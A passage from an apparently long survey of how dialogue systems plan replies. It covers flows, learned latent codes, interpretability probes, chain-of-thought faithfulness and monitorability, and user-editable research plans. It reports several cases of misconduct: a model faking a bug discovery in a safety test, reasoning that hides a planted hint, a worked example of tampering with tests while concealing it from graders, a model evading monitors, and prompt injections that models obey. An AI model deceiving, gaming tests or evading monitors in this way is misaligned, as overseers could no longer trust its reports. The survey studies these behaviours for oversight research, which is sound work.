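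A company that mainly wants to prevent forbidden changes may not need a flow. *PolicyGuard* (2026), an earlier system from the same group, checks each change against the rules just before the agent makes it. At the airline, GPT-5.4 with this check succeeded four times out of four on every task where it had to refuse a forbidden change, compared with 92% of those tasks with the guide. On tasks where it had to make a permitted change, the guide did better, with 35% compared with 19% for the check. The guide was also better at stopping simulated customers who lied to get forbidden changes. They succeeded in 8.7% of attempts against the guide, 12.5% against the check and 20% against the free agent.

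### Delay, rigidity and upkeep

The guide adds $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of a conversation and makes the conversation about five and a half times as long. A simulated conversation with the shop took 194 seconds instead of 35, with almost no improvement in success. Most of the extra cost comes from the verifier's long written checks. Rasa's design should be cheaper, because the model writes only a few short commands and code does the rest.

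The rigidity of flows is harder to measure. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline forbids. A good agent refuses but suggests cancelling the ticket and booking a new one. A flow for changing tickets would end with the refusal unless the developer had thought of this alternative. When a customer asks Rasa's example assistant to add her partner to a credit card, it can only apologise, because no flow covers the request. The developer can add a flow, but only after noticing that customers need it.

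When an assistant has too many flows to fit in the model's input, Rasa's software first selects the 20 that best match the customer's message. Bocklisch and colleagues report that the right flow was always among them. But their test assistant had only 14 flows, so if they measured this on it, the selection would always have included every flow.

Language models can now draft the flows, which moves much of the work from writing to review. Balaji and colleagues had a model generate ten procedures in under an hour and asked five call-centre workers to review each one. The workers unanimously approved only four procedures, though they also judged whether each was suitably difficult for a test. Kang and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's graphs by hand and used them without edits, but they warn that a generated graph can copy errors from the company's rules or add restrictions that the rules don't contain.

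Rules in plain text are easier to change, because a manager only has to rewrite a sentence, but she can't be sure that the agent will follow the new version. When Yao and colleagues removed the shop's rules from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell by only 4.4 points, probably because the model had been relying mostly on common sense. At the airline, where the rules were less intuitive, the rate fell by 22.4 points. With a flow, a developer can see that a new step is in place and test what happens when a conversation reaches it.

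A flow also makes some failures easier to trace. In 10 of the guided agent's 18 failures in telephone support, the verifier's instruction to hand the customer to a member of staff came too early. In the other eight, the agent missed a handover that was due between two of the verifier's checks. A developer could respond to the first fault by tightening the condition for a handover and to the second by adding a check, though the extra check would increase the delay.

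## Plans the model learns for itself

Flows and dialogue acts cover only what their designers thought of. Some researchers instead let the model learn its own plans, the latent actions mentioned in the first section. A latent action is a setting of a few internal variables, and training gives these variables whatever meanings help the model do its task. Nobody has to define a list of acts or label conversations with them.

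Latent actions also make reinforcement learning easier. Suppose an assistant writes ten replies of 15 words each and receives one reward at the end. Training has to divide credit for that reward among 150 choices if each word is a choice, but among only ten if the assistant chooses one plan per reply. The Stanford bargaining bots got the same benefit from hand-made acts, but such acts suit only simple domains, where a designer can list everything the system might need to do.

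### A code of ten numbers

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Tiancheng Zhao, Kaige Xie and Maxine Eskenazi present a method called LaRL. In its most successful versions, the plan is a code of ten numbers, each from 1 to 20, which allows $20^{10}$ codes, or about 10 trillion. The planner reads the conversation and picks the ten numbers. The generator then writes the reply from the code alone, so $p(y \mid x, z) = p(y \mid z)$. This rules out bypass. The generator can't ignore the code either, because it has no other information about what to write.

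Training has two stages. In the first, the planner and generator learn together to imitate human replies by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the planner's codes let the generator reproduce the human reply $y$. The second is a small penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) for departing from $p(z)$, which gives every code the same probability. Without the penalty, the planner put so much probability on its preferred codes that it rarely tried others in the second stage. Its best score in the item-splitting game from *Deal or No Deal?* was 4.23, compared with 7.27 with the penalty.

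Researchers usually train latent variables with an additional network that chooses the code using the human reply. The generator is therefore trained on codes based on information the planner won't have in a real conversation. When Zhao and colleagues trained their MultiWOZ model this way, its perplexity was 12.0, compared with 4.05 when they trained the generator on the planner's own codes.

In the second stage, training uses rewards to update the planner, much as it did for the Stanford bots' manager, except that the planner chooses among codes instead of acts. The generator stays fixed after the first stage, so the rewards can change which code the planner chooses but not how the generator words it.

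The reward for the game came from negotiations with a simulated partner, and the reward for MultiWOZ came from the success rate of the model's replies in finished human conversations. The table compares LaRL with models that treat each word as a choice. The "Different messages" column shows how many distinct messages each model used across the test games.

| Model | Game score | Games with a deal | Different messages | MultiWOZ success | MultiWOZ BLEU |
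|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, imitation only | 3.75 | 59% | 109 | 61.0% | 18.9 |
| Words, with reward | 7.61 | 86% | 5 | 79.1% | 1.4 |
| Codes, imitation only | 2.65 | 41% | 58 | 57.4% | 19.1 |
| Codes, with reward | 7.27 | 87% | 202 | 79.2% | 12.8 |

The code model produced better language than the word model but did not earn higher rewards. The word model learned to win the game with five messages, mostly by repeating its demand until the simulated partner gave in. On MultiWOZ, it strung together placeholders for train numbers and days, which met the scoring program's criteria but made no sense. The code model still wrote readable sentences, though its BLEU score fell by a third.

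The code model's strategy may have been less varied than its 202 different messages suggest. In both of its published sample games, it requests certain items, the partner objects, and it requests the same items in other words, after which the partner agrees. The researchers didn't test the model on people. Takanobu and colleagues later tested an assistant built on LaRL with people, and it succeeded in 23% of conversations.

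### What code 7 means

A developer can override a LaRL code as easily as a dialogue act, and the generator then uses only the new code. But she doesn't know which numbers would make the assistant ask for a departure city, because Zhao and colleagues don't give meanings for the individual values. She could change the third number from 7 to 12 and guess its effect from the new replies, but that effect may depend on the other nine numbers.

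She could also collect the codes the planner chose when it asked for a city and reuse one of them. That might work, but only for this copy of the model. Retraining can change what each code means, so a rule such as "never use code 7 before the city is known" could become useless.

A generator that sees only its plan can still be hard to understand, contrary to what the first section suggested. In LaRL, the code accounts for everything specific in the reply, but developers can't read the code.

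### Codes for what a message does

Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, made learned codes easier to interpret. They again used the item-splitting game from their earlier work. Their model has 50 codes for each set of items on the table. They chose codes that helped to predict what happened after a message, whereas most earlier methods chose codes that helped to reproduce the message itself, which tends to group messages with similar wording.

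During training, the system tries all 50 codes for each human message. It keeps the one that best fits the message and predicts both the next message and the deal the players would reach if they stopped talking there. Cicero's researchers later defined a player's intent in a similar way. A planner then learns to choose a code from the conversation and the player's private values, and a generator learns to turn the code into words. The generator also reads the earlier messages but not the private values, so its only information about the player's goals comes from the code and the conversation.

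In a game with two books, one hat and two balls, one code produced both "i can give you the hat and 1 ball" and "i would like the books and a ball". These sentences share few words but describe the same split. A developer could name this code after reading a few samples, but another code produced the same split, and the names may not carry over to a game with different items.

The codes also helped the model compare its options. An end-to-end model that drafts several messages often produces several versions of the same offer. Yarats and Lewis had their model pick different codes first and write one message for each, then simulate how the game would end. Against a version that didn't look ahead, this method scored 8.41, compared with 7.81 for ordinary drafts.

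In 1,415 games involving people, the model with codes beat the word-by-word model in all three pairings, mostly by small margins. It scored 5.42 against 5.30 with imitation alone, 6.26 against 6.01 after reinforcement learning, and 7.45 against 6.99 when both models simulated how games would end. People scored 6.64. As in LaRL, reinforcement learning changed only the planner. A suitable code didn't guarantee a sensible message. In 1,000 simulated games, the model with codes contradicted itself in 23 messages, for example by demanding an item while offering to give it away, compared with 11 for a similar model without codes.

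### Learned acts with human names

A developer can read learned plans immediately if they start from human labels. Wu, Gung and colleagues (2023), in *DiactTOD*, built a booking assistant on this idea. A language model converts each written dialogue act into a list of numbers, so that acts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if two datasets name them differently. The planner predicts such a list, and the system looks up the nearest one in a table of permitted acts:

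$$z' = \arg\min_{z \in S} \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is the planner's prediction, $S$ is the table and $z'$ is the act that goes to the generator. Every entry in the table has a human-readable name. A developer can control the assistant by removing entries, such as acts that don't give the user a phone number. The planner's choice then moves to the nearest remaining act.

Wu and colleagues trained the model on five other collections of conversations and tested it on MultiWOZ without further training. Filtering the table raised success from 55.4% to 71.4%. The filter helped less after training on MultiWOZ, raising success from 76.2% to 78.9% in a version that had not been trained on the other five collections.

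These gains come partly from the scoring. The researchers wrote the filtering rules with the inform and success rates in mind, which rise when a reply includes requested details. In the test without further training, filtering lowered BLEU from 6.6 to 4.2. The researchers acknowledge that the two rates may not reflect real performance.

DiactTOD also loses some of the advantages of latent actions. A designer has to supply a list of acts, and most of the training datasets came with human labels. For the one without labels, the researchers used each reply as its own act. The generator reads the conversation as well as the act, so information can again bypass the plan.

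### Plans inside an end-to-end model

All these systems add a planned variable to the design. A defender of end-to-end generation could object that large language models already plan internally, so developers only need to find the plan. The best-known evidence comes from rhyme, such as Anthropic's example of a couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers had expected the model to write the second line word by word without much forethought.

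*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. The researchers traced features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. Features for possible rhyme words were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers could change how the line ended by suppressing the feature for one rhyme word and activating another. The same change elsewhere in the text had no effect.

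Results for other models are less consistent. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from internal activity at the line break in all three families of open-weight models they studied, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the line. A plan that a developer reads out of a model may therefore be information the model doesn't use. *What's the plan?*, which also tests many models, reports that researchers can change the rhyme by altering a model's internal activity, though a model may respond to an imposed rhyme without having chosen one itself.

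*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter test, in which the internal representation must cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, if a model plans to write "accountant", the plan should also make it write "an" instead of "a". Some models passed this test in simple cases. With couplets, they often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

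### Reading the words a model might say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal plans that can be read as words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a piece of internal activity makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activity at layer $\ell$ when the model processes word $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the activity at the last layer for that word or a later one. The researchers average the effect of small changes over 1,000 texts:

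$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying the current activity by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. Each word corresponds to a direction in the internal activity, so the researchers can also swap two words by exchanging the amounts of activity along their directions.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. The edit changed both the rhyming word and the word before it, as the stricter test requires.

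The method also worked on intermediate steps of reasoning. When the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

One example comes close to a plan for a conversational reply. A user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. While the model was still processing that message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safe". A developer could use such a readout to check whether a model that gave a careless reply had represented the dose as dangerous. But the researchers didn't swap these words for others, so the example doesn't establish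 that the words shaped the reply.

The lens can also reveal something missing from the text. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" as the model wrote that it would add the bug, before it had written anything that suggested deception.

These words account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity, though they matter more for reasoning than this share suggests. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Information about the language had reached the text by another route, much as the conversation can reach a generator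 without passing through its plan. Anthropic's summary of the research says that most of what the model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't use these representations.

The readout shows single words or fragments without their relationships, so "prompt" and "injection" appear as separate items, and some lists make no sense to people. The researchers can't predict which tasks will depend on the words in it. Developers also need access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model through an online service usually don't have.

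### A model built around named concepts

Guide Labs tried to make a model's internal concepts readable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues argue that tools applied after training explain a model that was never trained to make those explanations valid. Ma and Rui's finding that models may not use the rhyme information they contain illustrates the problem.

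Steerling-8B has a concept bottleneck, a layer that expresses the model's internal activity as a sum of concepts before the model chooses its words. In an ordinary language model, the score for a possible word $y$ is $h^\top W_y$, where $h$ is the final internal activity and $W_y$ is a list of numbers for that word. In outline, the bottleneck splits this score into

$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k\, e_k^\top W_y + r_y$$

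Here $c_k$ measures how active concept $k$ is, $e_k$ is the concept's direction, and $r_y$ is the remainder that the named concepts don't cover. Suppose the word "refund" has a score of 5, with 3 from a concept for returned goods, 1 from a concept for payments and 1 from the remainder. A developer can suppress the first concept without retraining the model, which would lower the score to 2.

To get labels for the named concepts, the researchers extracted free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained software to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). As in the open-conversation systems, software assigns the labels, and wrong labels could weaken control. The sum is exact even if a concept's name doesn't describe what the concept does.

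A fixed list of named concepts can't cover everything in language, so these designs also need an unnamed channel for information that bypasses the list. Madsen and colleagues report that as they trained models with more computing power, a larger share of the prediction went through the concepts, and the concepts matched their human labels more closely.

The concept bottleneck seems to reduce quality moderately. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. Those models also differ in their data and design, so the gap doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect. The researchers made a more direct comparison by training models with and without concepts at several sizes, and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters.

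The main limitation for planning a conversation is that the concepts explain the choice of words, not a decision about the whole reply. A developer could see that a concept for payments raised the score of "refund", but the transformer layers before the bottleneck set how active that concept is. The developer can't tell from the sum why those layers activated it, or whether the model should have asked for a receipt first.

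### Readable plans and complete ones

The table compares these methods with a designed dialogue act.

| Plan | What a developer can read | How she can override it | What it doesn't account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed act | A name such as request(departure_city) | Replace the act or write a rule | Anything the generator takes from the conversation |
| LaRL code | Ten numbers without names | Enter other numbers and see what happens | Nothing specific in the reply |
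| Yarats and Lewis's code | One number, which sample messages help to interpret | Choose another code | Details taken from earlier messages |
| DiactTOD act | The name of the nearest permitted act | Remove acts from the table | Anything the generator takes from the conversation |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | Swap one word for another | Most internal activity, including much routine language |
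| Steerling-8B concepts | Named concepts and their effect on each word | Strengthen or suppress a concept | The unnamed remainder and the reasons a concept is active |

None of these methods produces a plan that is both fully readable and complete. LaRL comes closest to completeness because its generator receives only the plan's codes, but nobody has named those codes. Designed acts are readable because people keep them short, so the generator has to get the missing details elsewhere.

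Which weakness matters more depends on the job. A developer trying to find out why a model gave dangerous medical advice may learn more from the Jacobian lens than from an act such as inform, which would look the same for good and bad advice. Designed acts work better for stopping a train assistant from stating a time before it knows the departure city, because a rule can check the act before the generator writes anything. With the lens, the developer would have to guess which words signal that the assistant is about to state a time. The assistant might still state one even if the lens showed none of those words, since routine replies can bypass the words that the lens detects.

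## Written reasoning as the plan

Many current assistants are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before each reply, so part of their planning is already in ordinary words. The model writes its reasoning $r$ from the conversation $x$, then writes the reply from both. The reasoning takes the place of the plan $z$, and one network writes both the plan and the reply, as in SimpleTOD. When a traveller asks for an evening train to Leeds without naming her departure station, the model might write, "She hasn't said where she is leaving from, so I should ask." A developer can read that sentence in the log and, if she runs the model herself, replace it before the model writes the reply.

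Written reasoning is harder to control than a dialogue act, however, because it has no fixed vocabulary. A rule can block inform(departure_time) because that act always has the same name. A reasoning model can word the decision to state a time in many ways, and the idea may appear in the reasoning, be dropped and return a paragraph later. To apply the rule, the developer needs a second language model, called a monitor, to read the reasoning, and the monitor can misread it.

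The reply may also not depend on the written reasoning, because the model can work out an answer internally without writing down the steps. Researchers check for this by changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or by planting a hint in the question to see whether the reasoning mentions it. Most of these tests use exam questions instead of conversations, since software can easily tell whether a multiple-choice answer has changed.

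### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant in four ways. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each.

In the first test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. If the model gave the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three had made no difference. In the second test, another model introduced a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The original model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the altered sentence gave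 20% instead of 24%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead.

The table shows results for six of the eight sets. The scores for cuts and mistakes range from 0 to 1. Each score is roughly the share of edits that changed the answer, averaged over the places where the researchers made the edits.

| Questions | Cuts | Mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
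|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On the two science sets in the table, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model would usually have given the same answer without reasoning first. On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers without making them more accurate, so a developer can't tell from a gain in accuracy whether the replies depend on the reasoning.

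The other two tests checked whether the reasoning helped for some reason other than its meaning. Replacing it with rows of dots, which gave the model just as much text to process, did not raise accuracy. When another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact wording probably didn't contain a hidden code. Both results are for a 2023 model, and later models may behave differently.

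If editing the written reasoning changes the answer, the answer depended on the text, but the text may still omit the main reason for it. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. The model may have reached it internally by the same steps it then wrote down, so the text can be accurate even if removing it has no effect. The model may also have corrected an inserted mistake. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, so they could rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but couldn't establish that any reasoning was faithful.

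Later work refined the measurement. *LIFT* (2025) calculates how much a cut lowers the probability of the model's answer $a$, even if the answer stays the same. The score for step $i$ is

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid x, r) - \log p(a \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with all its reasoning and 0.3 when the researchers remove everything from the third sentence on. The third sentence then scores ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. Removing text also avoids a problem with inserting mistakes, where an unnatural sentence can disturb the model for reasons unrelated to its content.

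Models rely more on their written reasoning when it has more structure. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that corrupting this reasoning changed models' answers much more often when they had split the question into smaller questions than when they had reasoned freely.

### Planting a hint

The second kind of test starts from a known influence on the answer. Researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model chooses B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Lie to Me* (2026), which ran the test on several families of models, reports that earlier work had found that reasoning models often fail to acknowledge such hints.

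Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran a large version of this test on 12 open-weight models and checked both the reasoning and the answer. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the hinted option over the right one. In 11.8% of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint, and in more than half, only the answer omitted it. The reasoning was therefore a much better, though incomplete, record of the hint's influence than the answer.

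The results varied with the type of hint. When the hint appealed to a professor's authority, both the reasoning and the answer mentioned it in 58.8% of cases. With the hints Young labels "unethical", the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not in 62.7% of cases, so a user who saw only the answer would not have known that the hint came up in the reasoning. How often the reasoning and the answer diverged also varied widely by model, at 94.7% of cases with Step-3.5-Flash but only 19.6% with Qwen3.5-27B.

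*Lie to Me* reports that every model family was less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. Young's 58.8% for the professor doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it counts only cases where both texts mentioned the hint and doesn't show how often the reasoning mentioned each type.

Hint tests cover only the influences that researchers plant. A model that always mentions professors may still omit an influence nobody thought to test, such as the order of the options. Mentioning a hint also doesn't prove that it decided the answer, because a model can choose the hinted option through its own mistake. Researchers therefore need to know what the model would have answered without the hint.

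*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The study took answers that had failed the hint test, replaced all the reasoning behind each with three dots, and had the model answer again. If the answer changed, the study counted the original reasoning as faithful, because the model had used it.

The two tests do measure different things, but this objection gives a developer limited reassurance. Suppose the professor's remark leads a model to write a plausible argument for B, and the model then chooses B because of that argument. Removing the argument might well change the answer. But someone who reads the argument would still believe that the model had weighed the evidence, and would look for an error in the argument when the cause was the professor's remark.

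*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) combined the two approaches by planting the hint in the reasoning itself, for example as a thought about avoiding Lincoln. Models then gave the discouraged answers much less often, although DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted the more plausible hints. The models seldom mentioned the planted text when they explained their answers. With the most extreme hints, disclosure was near zero for almost all questions. Qwen3-235B was more open about plausible hints but disclosed extreme ones only 17.9% of the time. A developer who wants to know why an assistant gave a reply should therefore read the stored reasoning instead of asking the assistant afterwards.

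### Steering a reply by editing the reasoning

Planted thoughts can also be useful. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) presents a method that requires no training, in which software monitors the reasoning as the model writes it. When a chosen trigger appears, such as the marker that opens the reasoning or the word "wait", the software inserts a sentence and the model continues from there. For example, if a user wants an itinerary without commas, the software can begin the reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

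The researchers tested the inserted sentence on 500 prompts with requirements that a program could check. It raised the share of fully compliant replies by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points over the plain prompt, depending on the model. The largest gain came from R1-Qwen-32B, an open model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, but that model's gain over a reminder in the prompt was only 1.9 points.

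A second experiment tested whether models would ignore instructions hidden in the material they had to work on, such as an order to the assistant inside a document. The researchers added a reminder to follow only the main task, placing it in the prompt, in the reasoning or in both. The table shows the share of hidden instructions that each model ignored.

| Model | No reminder | In the prompt | In the reasoning | In both |
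|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 15.4 points is for R1-Qwen-32B with a reminder in its reasoning, compared with no reminder. A reminder in the reasoning worked better than one in the prompt for two models, equally well for one, and worse for QwQ-32B. Using both worked best for every model, but the researchers didn't try putting the reminder in the prompt twice, so some of the benefit may come from repetition. They attribute the effect to the model attending mostly to the text it has already written, rather than to the prompt, while it reasons. Even with both reminders, the models still obeyed between a third and nearly three fifths of the hidden instructions.

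The effect on safety was larger. The test used 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The R1-Qwen models answered nearly all the harmless requests but refused fewer than 20% of the harmful ones. Starting their reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised refusals of harmful requests by about 40 percentage points. The two larger models answered less than 2% fewer of the harmless requests, and the drop was larger for the smallest model. With both this sentence and a prompt that put safety first, R1-Qwen-32B refused about 75% of harmful requests and answered about 95% of harmless ones.

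That sentence makes refusals more likely, but a developer has to experiment to find out by how much. It doesn't tell the model to refuse anything, so the result is not adherence in the sense used for dialogue acts. More detailed safety instructions produced more refusals of both kinds of request.

Edits at the start of the reasoning worked better than edits in the middle or at the end. The researchers suspect that a model is harder to redirect once it has reasoned at length in the wrong direction. A developer who finds a bad step should therefore probably delete it and everything after it, then have the model continue from there, rather than add a correction at the end.

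Most companies that sell access to their models don't let customers edit the reasoning. The researchers warn that allowing such edits could also help attackers get past a model's safeguards.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Developers who use the reasoning to catch bad behaviour might also want to penalise bad reasoning during training, but this can backfire. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a program that passes a set of tests. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, and tampering with the tests always works. An automated grader reads the reasoning and deducts 0.5 whenever the model writes that it will tamper.

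Honest work now earns 0.3 on average, tampering that the model admits in its reasoning earns 0.5, and tampering it doesn't admit earns 1. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches the model to tamper without admitting it. If the grader can't see the reasoning, tampering earns 1 either way, so training doesn't push the model to drop the admission. The model still learns to tamper, but a developer can find the admission in the log and repair the tests.

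OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring documented safety arguments to continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of its guidelines is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it.

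OpenAI had previously broken a rule of this kind by accident. Its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* states that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning but found that limited grading of chains of thought (CoT) had affected some released models. OpenAI corrected the fault and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with the analysis.

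Hiding the reasoning from graders removes only the direct pressure on it. A model that earns the same reward with shorter reasoning can still learn to write less, and companies have a reason to want short reasoning because they pay for the computing time.

### When the task needs the reasoning

The best reason to trust a model's written reasoning is that the model has to use it on tasks it can't do any other way. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this argument. Their model relied most on its reasoning for algebra problems, which it got right only 28% of the time without reasoning. In a separate test on adding between two and 16 numbers, models of the same size relied more on their reasoning when the sums were harder.

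*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) turns this into a two-part safety argument. Developers would first show that a model has no dangerous abilities without its written reasoning, and then that a monitor can detect any dangerous ability that the reasoning makes possible. The reasoning must be monitorable, but it doesn't have to be complete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone.

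That study supported the optimistic view. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. A small model with long reasoning could match a larger one with short reasoning and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

But the argument gets weaker as models improve, because they need written reasoning for fewer tasks. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of their eight sets of questions, written reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring written reasoning as one safeguard among several, but warned that this might be fragile and asked developers to consider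 how their design decisions would affect monitoring.

Monitoring also relies on models being unable to easily change their reasoning on request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented evidence for this in March 2026. Its test measures how often models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models complied less than 10% of the time, but did much better when the instruction was about the final answer. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times.

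Six months later, this reassurance no longer held for OpenAI's strongest model. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to in tests. OpenAI also reports that Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning. It concludes that developers need ways to check a model's alignment other than reading its chain of thought.

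A change in design may add to the problem. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes an architecture that lets OpenAI's models do more internal work before they write each token of reasoning, which could leave less of that work in the text. Astra uses such a design, called a looped transformer. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

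The newest study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), measured how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control their reasoning when they write it. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

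Their finding on reinforcement learning differs from the March study, in which a form of it made models more than ten times worse at controlling their reasoning. The effect may depend on the kind of training. Both measures are indirect. Inc. Russia reports that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors, and that this control doesn't prove an intention to deceive. OpenAI now checks monitorability during training and before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

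The limits of the argument matter more than the trend for planning a conversation, because few of the replies discussed so far require much reasoning. Working out that a traveller hasn't named her station is more like the easy science questions than the algebra, and a model can do it without writing the thought down. The written reason for such a reply may be accurate, but the task doesn't require the model to use it. A developer could make the reply depend on the written reason by giving the model that writes the reply only that reason and not the conversation, much as LaRL's generator receives only its codes.

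## Users who read and edit the plan

In most of the systems described so far, a developer reads and corrects the plans. Some assistants instead show each plan to the user and wait for her to approve or change it. She knows what she wants better than any developer does, but she may not recognize a bad plan.

The research modes of chatbots let users read and edit the plan. Suppose a user asks Google's Gemini for a report on heating old houses. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, Gemini first writes a research plan, and the user can click "Edit plan" or "Start research". The report usually takes five to ten minutes, so correcting a misunderstanding beforehand saves time. Popular Science's *How to use Google Deep Research to save hours of time* explains that "Edit plan" returns the user to the chat. She might ask for more on running costs, and Gemini then revises the plan.

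According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can edit the plan before the research starts. While the research is running, they can change which sources it may use or interrupt it to change its focus.

### Accepting a plan in Magentic-UI

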